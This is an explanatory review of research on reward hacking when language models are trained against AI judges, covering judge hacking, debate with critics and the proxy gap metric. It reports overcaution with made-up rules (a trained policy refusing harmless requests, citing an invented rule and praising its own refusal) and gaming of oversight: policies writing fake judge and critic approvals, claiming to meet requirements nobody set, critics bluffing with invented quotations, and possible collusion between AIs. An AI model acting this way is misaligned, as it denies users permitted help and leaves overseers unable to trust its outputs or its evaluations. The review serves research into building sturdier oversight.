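By step 150, the weakest of the three judges accepted nearly everything, and the policy had lost most of its ability to solve the problems. The strongest judge did much better, but its feedback still improved only the policy's score. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, and average accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any pair. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with much larger models in the no-critic baseline of their 2026 experiments.

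The answer that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 came from a run with the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge. Most mistakes the judges accepted were ordinary ones like this. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted answers that the answer key marked wrong. In 127, the policy had used the wrong method, such as leaving out a step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread the question. Most of the remaining 11 were either correct or answered an ambiguous question. Almost all the accepted answers were confident and well written. In most pairs they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge rejected, so the policy had not simply exploited a preference for length.

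The change is visible within a single policy on a problem about the population of a city, where the right answer is 12,000. Before training, the smaller policy gave two wrong answers, which the 3-billion-parameter judge scored at 0.15 and 0.32. At step 22, the policy miscalculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550 and answered 1,550, which the judge scored at 0.68.

The false acceptance rate could also rise because the policy stops failing on some problems, leaving only wrong answers that are harder to recognise. To check this, Wang looked at 324 problems that both policies had got wrong on every attempt before training. The fooled fraction on these problems was close to the overall fraction for all three Qwen2.5 judges, so a change in which problems the policy failed doesn't explain the rise.

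Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, earlier found the same pattern on GSM8K with newer Qwen3 models trained on their own verdicts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was this low because the required answer format left little room for reasoning. To separate changes in the answers from changes in the judge, Zhou had the original models judge wrong answers from before and after training. The share they wrongly accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion model.

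### What training on the answer key rules out

Accuracy might have stayed flat under a judge's reward only because the policy was too small or the training too short. Wang therefore repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After 150 steps, the larger policy's accuracy on 500 test problems had risen by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). This showed that the training method could improve this policy, and Wang attributes its flat accuracy under the judges to the judges' reward.

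The smaller policy gained 2.2 points when trained with the answer key, which is indistinguishable from zero (−1.5 to 5.9). Its failure to improve when trained with the judges may therefore have nothing to do with their errors. However, its accuracy was 32% after training with the answer key, so the training method is unlikely to explain the fall to 9% with the weakest judge in the table.

The difference between the two rewards is also small for the larger policy when the judge is good. The larger policy's best average gain under any judge was 3.7 points, though one run with the 3-billion-parameter judge gained 8.5 points at one stage. Wang did not test whether the gains under the judges were equivalent to zero, and the control had only two runs per policy, so training against a strong judge may well have improved the larger policy.

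Wang's control also cannot show whether the judges would have accepted more wrong answers anyway, because Wang gives no acceptance rates for the runs with the answer key. Any training might make a model's mistakes more fluent. Zhou's similar control does address this. Training on exact matches with the answer key raised accuracy by three points and left the judge's overestimate almost unchanged, while training on the judge's verdicts increased the overestimate by about 14 points.

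A developer who watches accuracy during training could easily miss the problem, because accuracy rose at first in 11 of Wang's 12 pairs. For the smaller policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 23% to 47%. During training, the policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it often fails problems that it would solve by always taking the most probable token. Training made these random picks less varied. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy with random picks had risen by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 points for the larger one. Accuracy with the most probable tokens had changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

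The same thing happened when the answer key provided the reward, so it isn't a sign of judge hacking. But rising training accuracy can hide hacking, because the judge may already be accepting many more wrong answers. In 33 of the 42 runs with a judge's reward, the fooled fraction had reached 0.3 before training accuracy peaked.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If the speed of hacking depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy, a judge that works today will become easier to exploit as the models it oversees improve. If it depends on the judge's own ability instead, developers could rely on a good judge for longer. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge further made hacking faster, but this result fits both explanations, because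 weakening the judge also widens the gap.

Wang tried to separate the explanations by finding cases where the weaker judge had the larger lead over its policy. The measure of a judge's ability was its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge's lead was

$$\text{lead} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy accuracy}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

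with both quantities measured before training. Wang chose two comparisons before running any experiments with the 3-billion-parameter judge, which appears in both.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Steps until *h* reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
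| B | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In each comparison, the judge with the larger lead reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 much sooner than the other judge, and its false acceptance rate rose further. If the size of the lead determined how quickly a judge was fooled, that judge should have taken at least as long as the other to reach 0.5. The judge with the higher AUC did better in both comparisons.

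The evidence from all 12 pairs is less clear. The fooled fraction late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the lead (−0.80 to 0.34). But the interval for the difference between these correlations just reaches zero, as does the interval for the difference between the correlations with the speed of hacking, so 12 pairs cannot formally separate the two explanations. For a single policy, the lead is the AUC on another scale minus a constant, so both rank the judges identically. Only differences between the two policies can separate the explanations, and two policies of similar size provide little information.

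AUC also depends on the policy being judged. Wang calculated it from each policy's own answers, and all four judges tested with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.740 with the smaller policy and 0.677 with the larger one. Better policies seem to make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Wang's measure of the judge's ability may already include some of the effect of a capability gap.

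The experiment also barely covers the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). Its fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 18 steps, compared with 17 for a judge the same size as the policy, so the difference in size had no visible effect. But the two judges came from different model generations, and both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. A judge much weaker than its policy might still behave differently.

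Size and AUC left much of the variation between judges unexplained. Within each model family, the larger judge had the lower fooled fraction, but fooled fractions also differed between families. With the smaller policy, the three largest judges had fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo), although the Llama and OLMo judges had started with nearly the same false acceptance rate (28% and 27%) and similar AUCs. Wang screened eight other statistics for a better predictor of how much a judge's errors would grow. The one Wang selected did not predict this better than AUC on three new judges, but three are too few for a fair test, because a random ranking would put them in the right order one time in six.

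A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can even be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* included a judge fine-tuned to check maths answers and the model it was based on. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at assessing real attempts but more likely to accept certain empty ones. This suggests that the risk depends on both the policy and the judge, because the judge can wrongly reward an answer only if the policy gives it.

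Wang's single-author study covers small models on one kind of problem. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI system, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the figures and text. The judges gave their verdicts in one token, without reasoning first. Wang wrote down the plan for each stage before its runs and reports where the work departed from it, which makes the two comparisons more credible than if Wang had picked them afterwards. With only two comparisons, the study gives good reason to doubt that the gap alone determines the pace, but weaker reason to conclude that the gap has no effect.

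### When the true score comes from another model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests in a larger experiment whether judges that reason before they answer are harder to exploit. The tasks were general chatbot requests, such as writing an essay, which have no answer key. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore followed Gao and colleagues in using a stronger model to supply the true score. This "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which rated answers from 0 to 9.

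The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these ratings. Some gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to predict the scores. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

All the policies trained against judges without reasoning learned to get nearly the highest possible scores from them, while their scores from the gold judge eventually collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Neither penalising a policy for moving away from its original behaviour nor giving the judge a checklist written by the gold judge for each request helped.

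With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Tests on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this, because the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.86).

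The most successful policy trained with a reasoning judge raised its scores by fooling the judges. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from this policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B. It routinely refused harmless requests, claimed that an invented rule prohibited them, and added text praising its own refusal. Both the reasoning judge that trained it and the gold judge gave these outputs high scores, even though the researchers had told the judges to watch for answers written to win a high score. The gold judge still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

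The policy also did well in the creative writing category of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. It scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard technical questions. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard technical questions, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. This second policy had learned to add requirements that the user never asked for and then claim to have met them. An 8-billion-parameter model had thus found ways to mislead much stronger judges that were not used in its training, though these benchmark models date from 2025 and later judges may resist such tricks better.

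The reasoning judges' advantage depended on imitating the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the gold judge's scores collapsed just as they had with judges that didn't reason. Imitation may have taught the smaller judges better standards. It may also have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so that a policy that exploited the small judge also exploited the gold judge. The outputs support the second explanation for the late surge in scores, though both could be true.

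This limits what a "gold" score from a model can show. When the gold score falls while the training judge's score rises, the policy is exploiting errors that the two judges don't share, which is good evidence of hacking. When both scores rise, the answers may have improved, or the policy may be exploiting errors that both judges make. The gold score can't distinguish these two cases, however strong the gold judge is on ordinary answers. In this experiment, people had to read the outputs to find out which had happened.

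Using a gold judge from a different model family reduces the problem only to the extent that its errors differ from the training judge's. Wang gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge the wrong answers that Qwen judges had accepted in their runs. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's false acceptance rate, but those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges raised it somewhat, with fooled fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. In Zhou's experiment, self-training raised a Gemma judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers from 76% to 92% and a Llama judge's from 48% to 57%.

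Answer keys have errors too, but of a different kind. Of the 17 right answers that Wang found marked wrong, 12 came from the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Correcting for them lowers that pair's fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37. The software had misread answers with another number after the result, such as "240 oysters in 2 hours". That mistake does not depend on how convincing an answer is, so a policy that learns to persuade its judge does not also learn to exploit errors in the key.

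## What training with a critic does to the judge's errors

In all the training runs described so far, the judge heard only from the side that gained when the judge said yes. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran that kind of training, then repeated it with a critic, using the same problems and judge. They published the results in August 2026.

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems came from a private collection resembling the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Half were used for training and half for validation. The policy initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge but soon overtook it. The experiment therefore covers the case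 where the judge is weaker than the policy, which Wang's small-model runs barely tested.

The author's reward *r* was the share of eight votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. One model played both roles under different instructions. At each training step, the software picked a turn at random, generated everything before it once, and had the model write several versions of that turn. It then continued from each version to a verdict and compared the rewards. When the chosen turn was the solution, each version therefore got its own critique before the judge scored it.

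Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training, whether the judge accepts more wrong answers or rejects more right ones.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while its MCC fell steadily. The author's accuracy on validation problems peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the rewards rose less, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

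The peak was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. It was 77.3% when the answer key replaced the judge. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points lost to the judge's errors, or about 45%.

The two-point difference is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the validation results themselves to locate each run's peak, which slightly inflates all three figures. The figure for the answer key comes from one run, the figure without a critic from three, and the figure with a critic from four.

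In practice, keeping accuracy from falling after its peak matters more than reaching a slightly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic may not be the only cause of this stability. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the author's solutions. The author therefore changed more slowly, which alone would delay hacking. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none of them tests the effect of slower learning. But slower learning cannot easily explain the higher peak, and there are signs that the debate runs had stabilized and were not just declining more slowly.

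Those signs come from matches between players from different stages of training. In self-play, a stable win rate may mean that neither player is improving or that both are improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of the author against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The critic clearly improved during roughly the first 25% of training and the author during the first 40%. After that, neither consistently beat its own earlier versions, and the players did not appear to cycle through strategies. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time.

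### What the author learned without a critic

Wang's small policies mostly fooled their judges with ordinary mistakes written confidently. The Gemini author went further, inserting comments that called the solution correct, written as if by the judge or by the critic mentioned in its instructions. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed.

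In one published example, a boss places letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The author reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the subsets gives 704.

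No critic took part in this run, but after its calculation the author wrote a review by "Bob", the critic's name in the instructions, who agreed with every step and found no flaw. The author then added several remarks by a "judge" who praised the logic, and ended with repeated lines about being rewarded. The real judge restated the argument and accepted the answer. It did not notice that its restatement had the secretary typing letter 9 last, although the author had put that letter first.

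Lapses of this kind became more common as training went on. The judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the author's steps without testing them. The judge's weights never changed, so the new style of answer must have caused this. A judge's error rates before training are therefore weak evidence of how carefully it will read later answers.

Tricks like these also carry over from one problem to another. Training on the answer key raised rewards much more on the training problems than on the validation problems. Training on the judge's verdicts left a smaller gap, with or without a critic. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap widened a great deal with the answer key and only a little with the judge. They suggest that a mathematical skill helps with some questions, while a weakness in the judge may be exploitable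 on nearly all of them. If so, the policy may need to fool the judge on only a few problems to learn a habit that carries over to the rest.

### What the critic learned

The impersonation and the other tricks did not become established when a critic was present, although the author still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solution step by step.

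In one run, the author had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. It calculated the product using the lowest value that a partial test allowed for one of them, about 3.62. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that the quantity can never equal this value. The judge confirmed this, reasoning that at 3.62 the three positive numbers in the problem would have to be equal, and since their product is 1, each would be 1 and their sum would be 3. It ruled against the author without finding the right answer. The author's answer, about 15.86, was close to the true minimum of about 15.97, so a judge with only a rough idea of the answer would probably have accepted it.

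Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work this way, with the critic reducing a hard question to an easy check. But the experiment's rules make the judge's task harder than necessary. Because only the final answer counts, a judge who confirms a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem to be sure of the verdict. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

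The critic's other habits were less helpful. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It objected to ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and this sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority. It used bold type and capital letters and, according to Kenton and colleagues' article about the experiment, claimed that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

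The critic behaved this way despite its instruction to act as an honest broker, because the reward had overridden that instruction. After training, it behaved the same way under alternative instructions to present the strongest case against the author and never suggest that a solution was right.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to train a better critic. They froze the author, using the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rewarded the critic according to the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could therefore recognise wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

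In normal debate training, the critic only has to lower the judge's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, whether or not the answer is right. It can do that by finding a real mistake or by exploiting one of the judge's weaknesses. The critic that had to tell the truth improved slowly, which suggests that exploiting weaknesses is often easier.

### A judge that cannot check the argument

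In further runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve a problem by itself. They then compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the author.

Without a critic, the policy hacked the weakened judge very quickly. The critic slowed the fall in MCC, and the rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the author's accuracy almost matched its accuracy with the normal judge and a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate as the normal judge's. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a poor start slows learning. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference because the critic had already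 kept the MCC stable.

The debates were worse than these results suggest. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the author's solution or claiming that the author had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. The author also argued badly, using accusations and capital letters in its rebuttal. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

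Elasky and colleagues had concluded from untrained models that a critic helps only if the judge treats its objection as a claim to verify. The weakened judge had no room to do this. The improvement with a rebuttal suggests that the author can do part of the checking. The author benefits from pointing out that the critic invented a quotation, and the judge can confirm this by looking at the solution. A rebuttal would not help against a false claim about a calculation that the judge cannot follow.

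### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the author to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy began far lower than under normal instructions because the author obeyed. The author sometimes revealed the instruction, once writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as under normal instructions.

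This happened with and without a critic, so the reward was mostly responsible. Right answers were easier to defend than wrong ones, and the author got more reward for giving them. As before, the critic raised the peak and delayed the judge's decline. With the weakened judge and no critic, hacking developed more slowly than under normal instructions. The researchers think that the policy first spent about 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt, and that its rewards were already high by then, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

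In some runs with the weakened judge, the critic was instructed to cause the wrong verdict every time. It invented arithmetic errors throughout training, the judge accepted them, and the judge's MCC was lower than with an ordinary critic. The author's peak accuracy was still about the same, so a policy does not always learn its judge's errors.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model can easily abandon an instruction in its prompt, but it might not so easily abandon a goal it acquired in earlier training. Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that two AIs that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose debate for models that are not yet misaligned.

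### Alternatives that did not help

A critic takes a lot of resources, so the team looked for less demanding ways to protect the judge. In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The team expected a correct solution to make the flaws in a wrong one more obvious. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the ordinary judge, because the judge chose by qualities other than correctness. In the second, the policy had to present its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

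Debates that allowed draws, and debates against a critic that did not learn, did no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train alongside the author. This appears to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-*n* experiments in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, where unselected critiques brought most of the benefit and optimising the critic added little. The reason may be that in training, unlike in best-of-*n* selection, the author can gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks, just as it learns what a fixed judge overlooks. This explanation is still a guess because the results with fixed critics come from preliminary runs.

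### When critics make estimates too low

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic against a frozen judge, in work that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own. Both players were Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. The questions were the harder ones from MATH, a public set of competition problems. In the short version of the debate, the judge read a proposal and a critique. In the long version, it also read a rebuttal and a final response from the critic.

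The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, its final accuracy under both versions of debate was between the results for consultancy and for training on the answer key. With the stronger judge, all the protocols gave similar results because that judge could tell right proposals from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

The judge's verdicts still got worse. In the long version with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 of about 100 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and by less. The estimation bias had the opposite sign from the runs without a critic, in which Wang's judges and Kenton and colleagues' judge accepted too many answers.

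Transcripts show that the critics learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or not good enough as a proof, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the long version, the critic also learned to agree at first that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final response, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge usually sided with the critic.

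The game encourages this because the critic always has the last word and gains only when the judge rejects the proposal, so it loses reward by being honest about a right answer. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would work or whether critics would find subtler tricks.

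The results are preliminary. The main comparison comes from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the instructions for debate than those for consultancy. They also didn't run a comparison with an untrained critic. The evidence that accuracy rose over consultancy is therefore weaker than the evidence of spurious critiques, which appeared with both judges and can be seen clearly in the transcripts.

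### How an underrating judge can still teach

A proposer can improve even while the judge rejects most of its right answers, because training compares answers to the same question. Wells and colleagues subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score, so a penalty that falls equally on every answer cancels out.

Suppose that a share *p* of the answers in a group are right, and that the judge accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The average score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. After subtracting it, the expected score is

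$$(1-p)(a-b) \ \text{ for a right answer and } \ -p\,(a-b) \ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

Training favours right answers whenever *a* is greater than *b*, even if both are small. The judge's bias, the average score minus *p*, does not appear in either expression.

The table applies this to groups of eight answers, four of them right. The acceptance rates are invented to show the range of possibilities.

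| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Bias (points) | Expected score of a right answer, relative to the group | Groups with every answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | +5 | +0.35 | almost none |
| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | −32.5 | +0.125 | 20% |
| Very harsh critic | 5% | 1% | −47 | +0.02 | 78% |
| Critic whose attacks always work equally well | 10% | 10% | −40 | 0 | 43% |
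| No critic, judge hacked by the author | 90% | 95% | +42.5 | −0.025 | almost none |

With the harsh critic, the judge is far too pessimistic, but it is still six times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, up from four and a half times before training. It accepts fewer answers than before, but its acceptances are no less reliable, and the proposer can learn from them.

The last two columns show that as the judge accepts fewer answers, the average difference in score between right and wrong answers shrinks, and more groups carry no information because all eight answers get the same score. This slows learning and makes it depend more on chance. Averaging several votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, helps somewhat, because an answer that wins one vote in eight still ranks above one that wins none.

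The two directions of error also have different causes. In the last row, the author itself has been searching for the judge's weaknesses, and it finds wrong answers that score at least as well as right ones. Further training then makes those answers more common. A critic searching for the judge's weaknesses finds ways to lower the score of any answer. This does little harm to the ranking as long as the critic lowers the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, which is likely when it can point to real mistakes. If the judge responds to tone alone, that advantage disappears and the proposer learns nothing.

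Kenton and colleagues accept some pessimism on similar grounds. After training, they would discard the critic and keep only the author's first answer, so they mostly do not mind what the critic writes if it leads to better solutions. A judge that is hard to satisfy forces the author to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution. However, they add that the critic's hacking does not inspire confidence, and their preliminary runs give them reason to worry.

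### Why the critics behaved differently

In those preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias, its tendency to give longer arguments more credit than they deserved. The author's accuracy then collapsed. Without the length limit, the same kind of models and problems had produced a critic even more dominant than the one in Wells and colleagues' experiment.

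The two experiments differed in several other ways as well.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Private, similar to the AIME | Harder part of MATH |
| Players | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | 50, 100 or 150 words | At most 768 tokens (very roughly 550 words) |
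| Last speaker | Critic, or author if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Judge's errors | MCC stable for much longer | More and more right answers rejected |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Easy questions could also directly encourage spurious critiques. If 90% of proposals are right, only one in ten contains a real mistake for the critic to report, and the critic must win the other nine some other way. On the harder problems, where the author initially got more than a third wrong, looking for real mistakes was a better strategy.

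The critic's short private reasoning may also have contributed. A critic with 768 tokens to think has little chance of checking a long solution, but it can make an accusation without checking anything. The judge's strength clearly mattered too. Wells and colleagues' stronger judge held out longer than their weaker one, and Kenton and colleagues' judge fell for bluffs once they removed its reasoning.

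Speaking last is less likely to be the main cause. The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main debate runs, and the normal judge usually recognized its bluffs. In one case, the critic objected to how a correct solution treated a sequence whose first term is zero, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Speaking last probably does more harm when the judge cannot do such checks, which would explain why a rebuttal helped only the weakened judge.

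No one has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The limit on critiques has the best evidence, because Kenton and colleagues also ran their own setup without it. But it is still unclear why the author's accuracy collapsed in those unlimited runs and kept rising in the runs by Wells and colleagues, since the critics dominated the judge in both. Perhaps when a critic wins nearly every time, the author's scores vary too little for it to learn from them, as in the table's third row. Wells and colleagues also trained for only about 100 steps and capped the length of every turn, so their critics may not have had the time or space to reach that point.

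### What word limits cost

Kenton and colleagues enforced the length limit by stating it in the critic's instructions and deducting reward in proportion to how far the critic exceeded it. Rebuttals had the same limit, but the author's solution did not, and both players could reason privately at length. The limit therefore restricts how much the critic can tell the judge, but not how thoroughly it can look for mistakes.

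They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the players in some way. Word limits contained the problem but did not remove it. With a 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive than with lower limits and occasionally dominated the game, though the author's accuracy stayed stable.

The runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar peak accuracies, so there is no sign that the tighter limits reduced peak accuracy on these problems. But contest problems have short solutions, and a critic can usually explain a decisive mistake in a few sentences. A subtle flaw in a long proof, or in a coding agent's work over several hours, may take far more than 150 words to explain. A critic that found such a flaw but had no room to explain it would lose to an author with no length limit, and the judge would again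 accept an answer it should have rejected. Kenton and colleagues want to find rules, or judges, that would let critics say more without making the judge easier to exploit.

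## How biased estimates distort the measured amount of reward hacking

Judge hacking moves a judge's estimates away from the truth, so an obvious way to measure it is to subtract the true score from the estimate. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the proxy gap of a policy π as

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

where *Ĵ* is the judge's average estimate of the policy's answers and *J* is their average true score. The gap is the judge's estimation bias on the answers of one policy at one point in training.

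A large gap need not mean a lot of hacking, because a judge also makes mistakes about the answers of a policy that nobody has optimised. If π₀ is the policy before training, the gap splits into two parts:

$$g(\pi) = \underbrace{g(\pi_0)}_{\text{gap before optimisation}} + \underbrace{g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)}_{\text{growth since}}$$

Only the growth in the gap can result from optimisation. Wahi gives the example of a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its gap is the same for every policy, so the growth is always zero. The judge still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the ones it rates highest does no harm.

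The size of a gap also depends on the scale. If a judge that rates answers from 0 to 9 adds two points to every rating, the gap rises by two but its growth stays the same. If someone converts the ratings and true scores to percentages, both the gap and its growth change. Wahi therefore warns against comparing gaps between unrelated benchmarks without calibration, and recommends always reporting the estimate and the true score alongside the gap.

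### Errors that cancel

With yes/no verdicts, the estimate and the true score are both shares of answers, so they have the same scale, but the gap between them can still mislead. The table shows an invented judge before training and two ways its verdicts might change. The lenient judge resembles those in training runs without a critic. The harsh judge resembles the one in Wells and colleagues' experiment, where critics learned to condemn every answer.

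| | Right answers | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Proxy gap | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lenient judge | 50% | 5% | 80% | 87.5% | +0.375 | 0.23 |
| Harsh judge | 70% | 60% | 5% | 29.5% | −0.405 | 0.35 |

Before training, the judge wrongly rejects 12 of every 100 answers and wrongly accepts another 12. It gets 24 verdicts wrong, but the gap is zero because the errors cancel.

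With the lenient judge, acceptance rises by 27.5 percentage points even though the policy has gotten worse. The problem is visible in the gap here because nearly all the judge's errors raise the estimate.

With the harsh judge, the policy has improved by 10 points while its acceptance rate has halved, so using the gap to measure hacking would give a negative amount. But the judge now rejects 42 of the 70 right answers, and its MCC has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking, so by their definition hacking has occurred, probably because of the critic. Yet 95% of the answers the judge accepts are now right, up from 80%.

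The gap can also change when the judge's error rates stay the same. If *p* is the share of right answers, the gap for the judge before training is

$$g = 0.30\,(1-p) - 0.20\,p = 0.30 - 0.50\,p$$

The gap falls to −0.10 if the policy improves from 60% to 80% correct, and rises to +0.10 if it declines to 40%. In the table, 0.05 of the lenient judge's gap comes from the policy's decline alone and 0.325 from the change in error rates. For the harsh judge, the two parts are −0.05 and −0.355.

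### How much of a measured gap was there from the start

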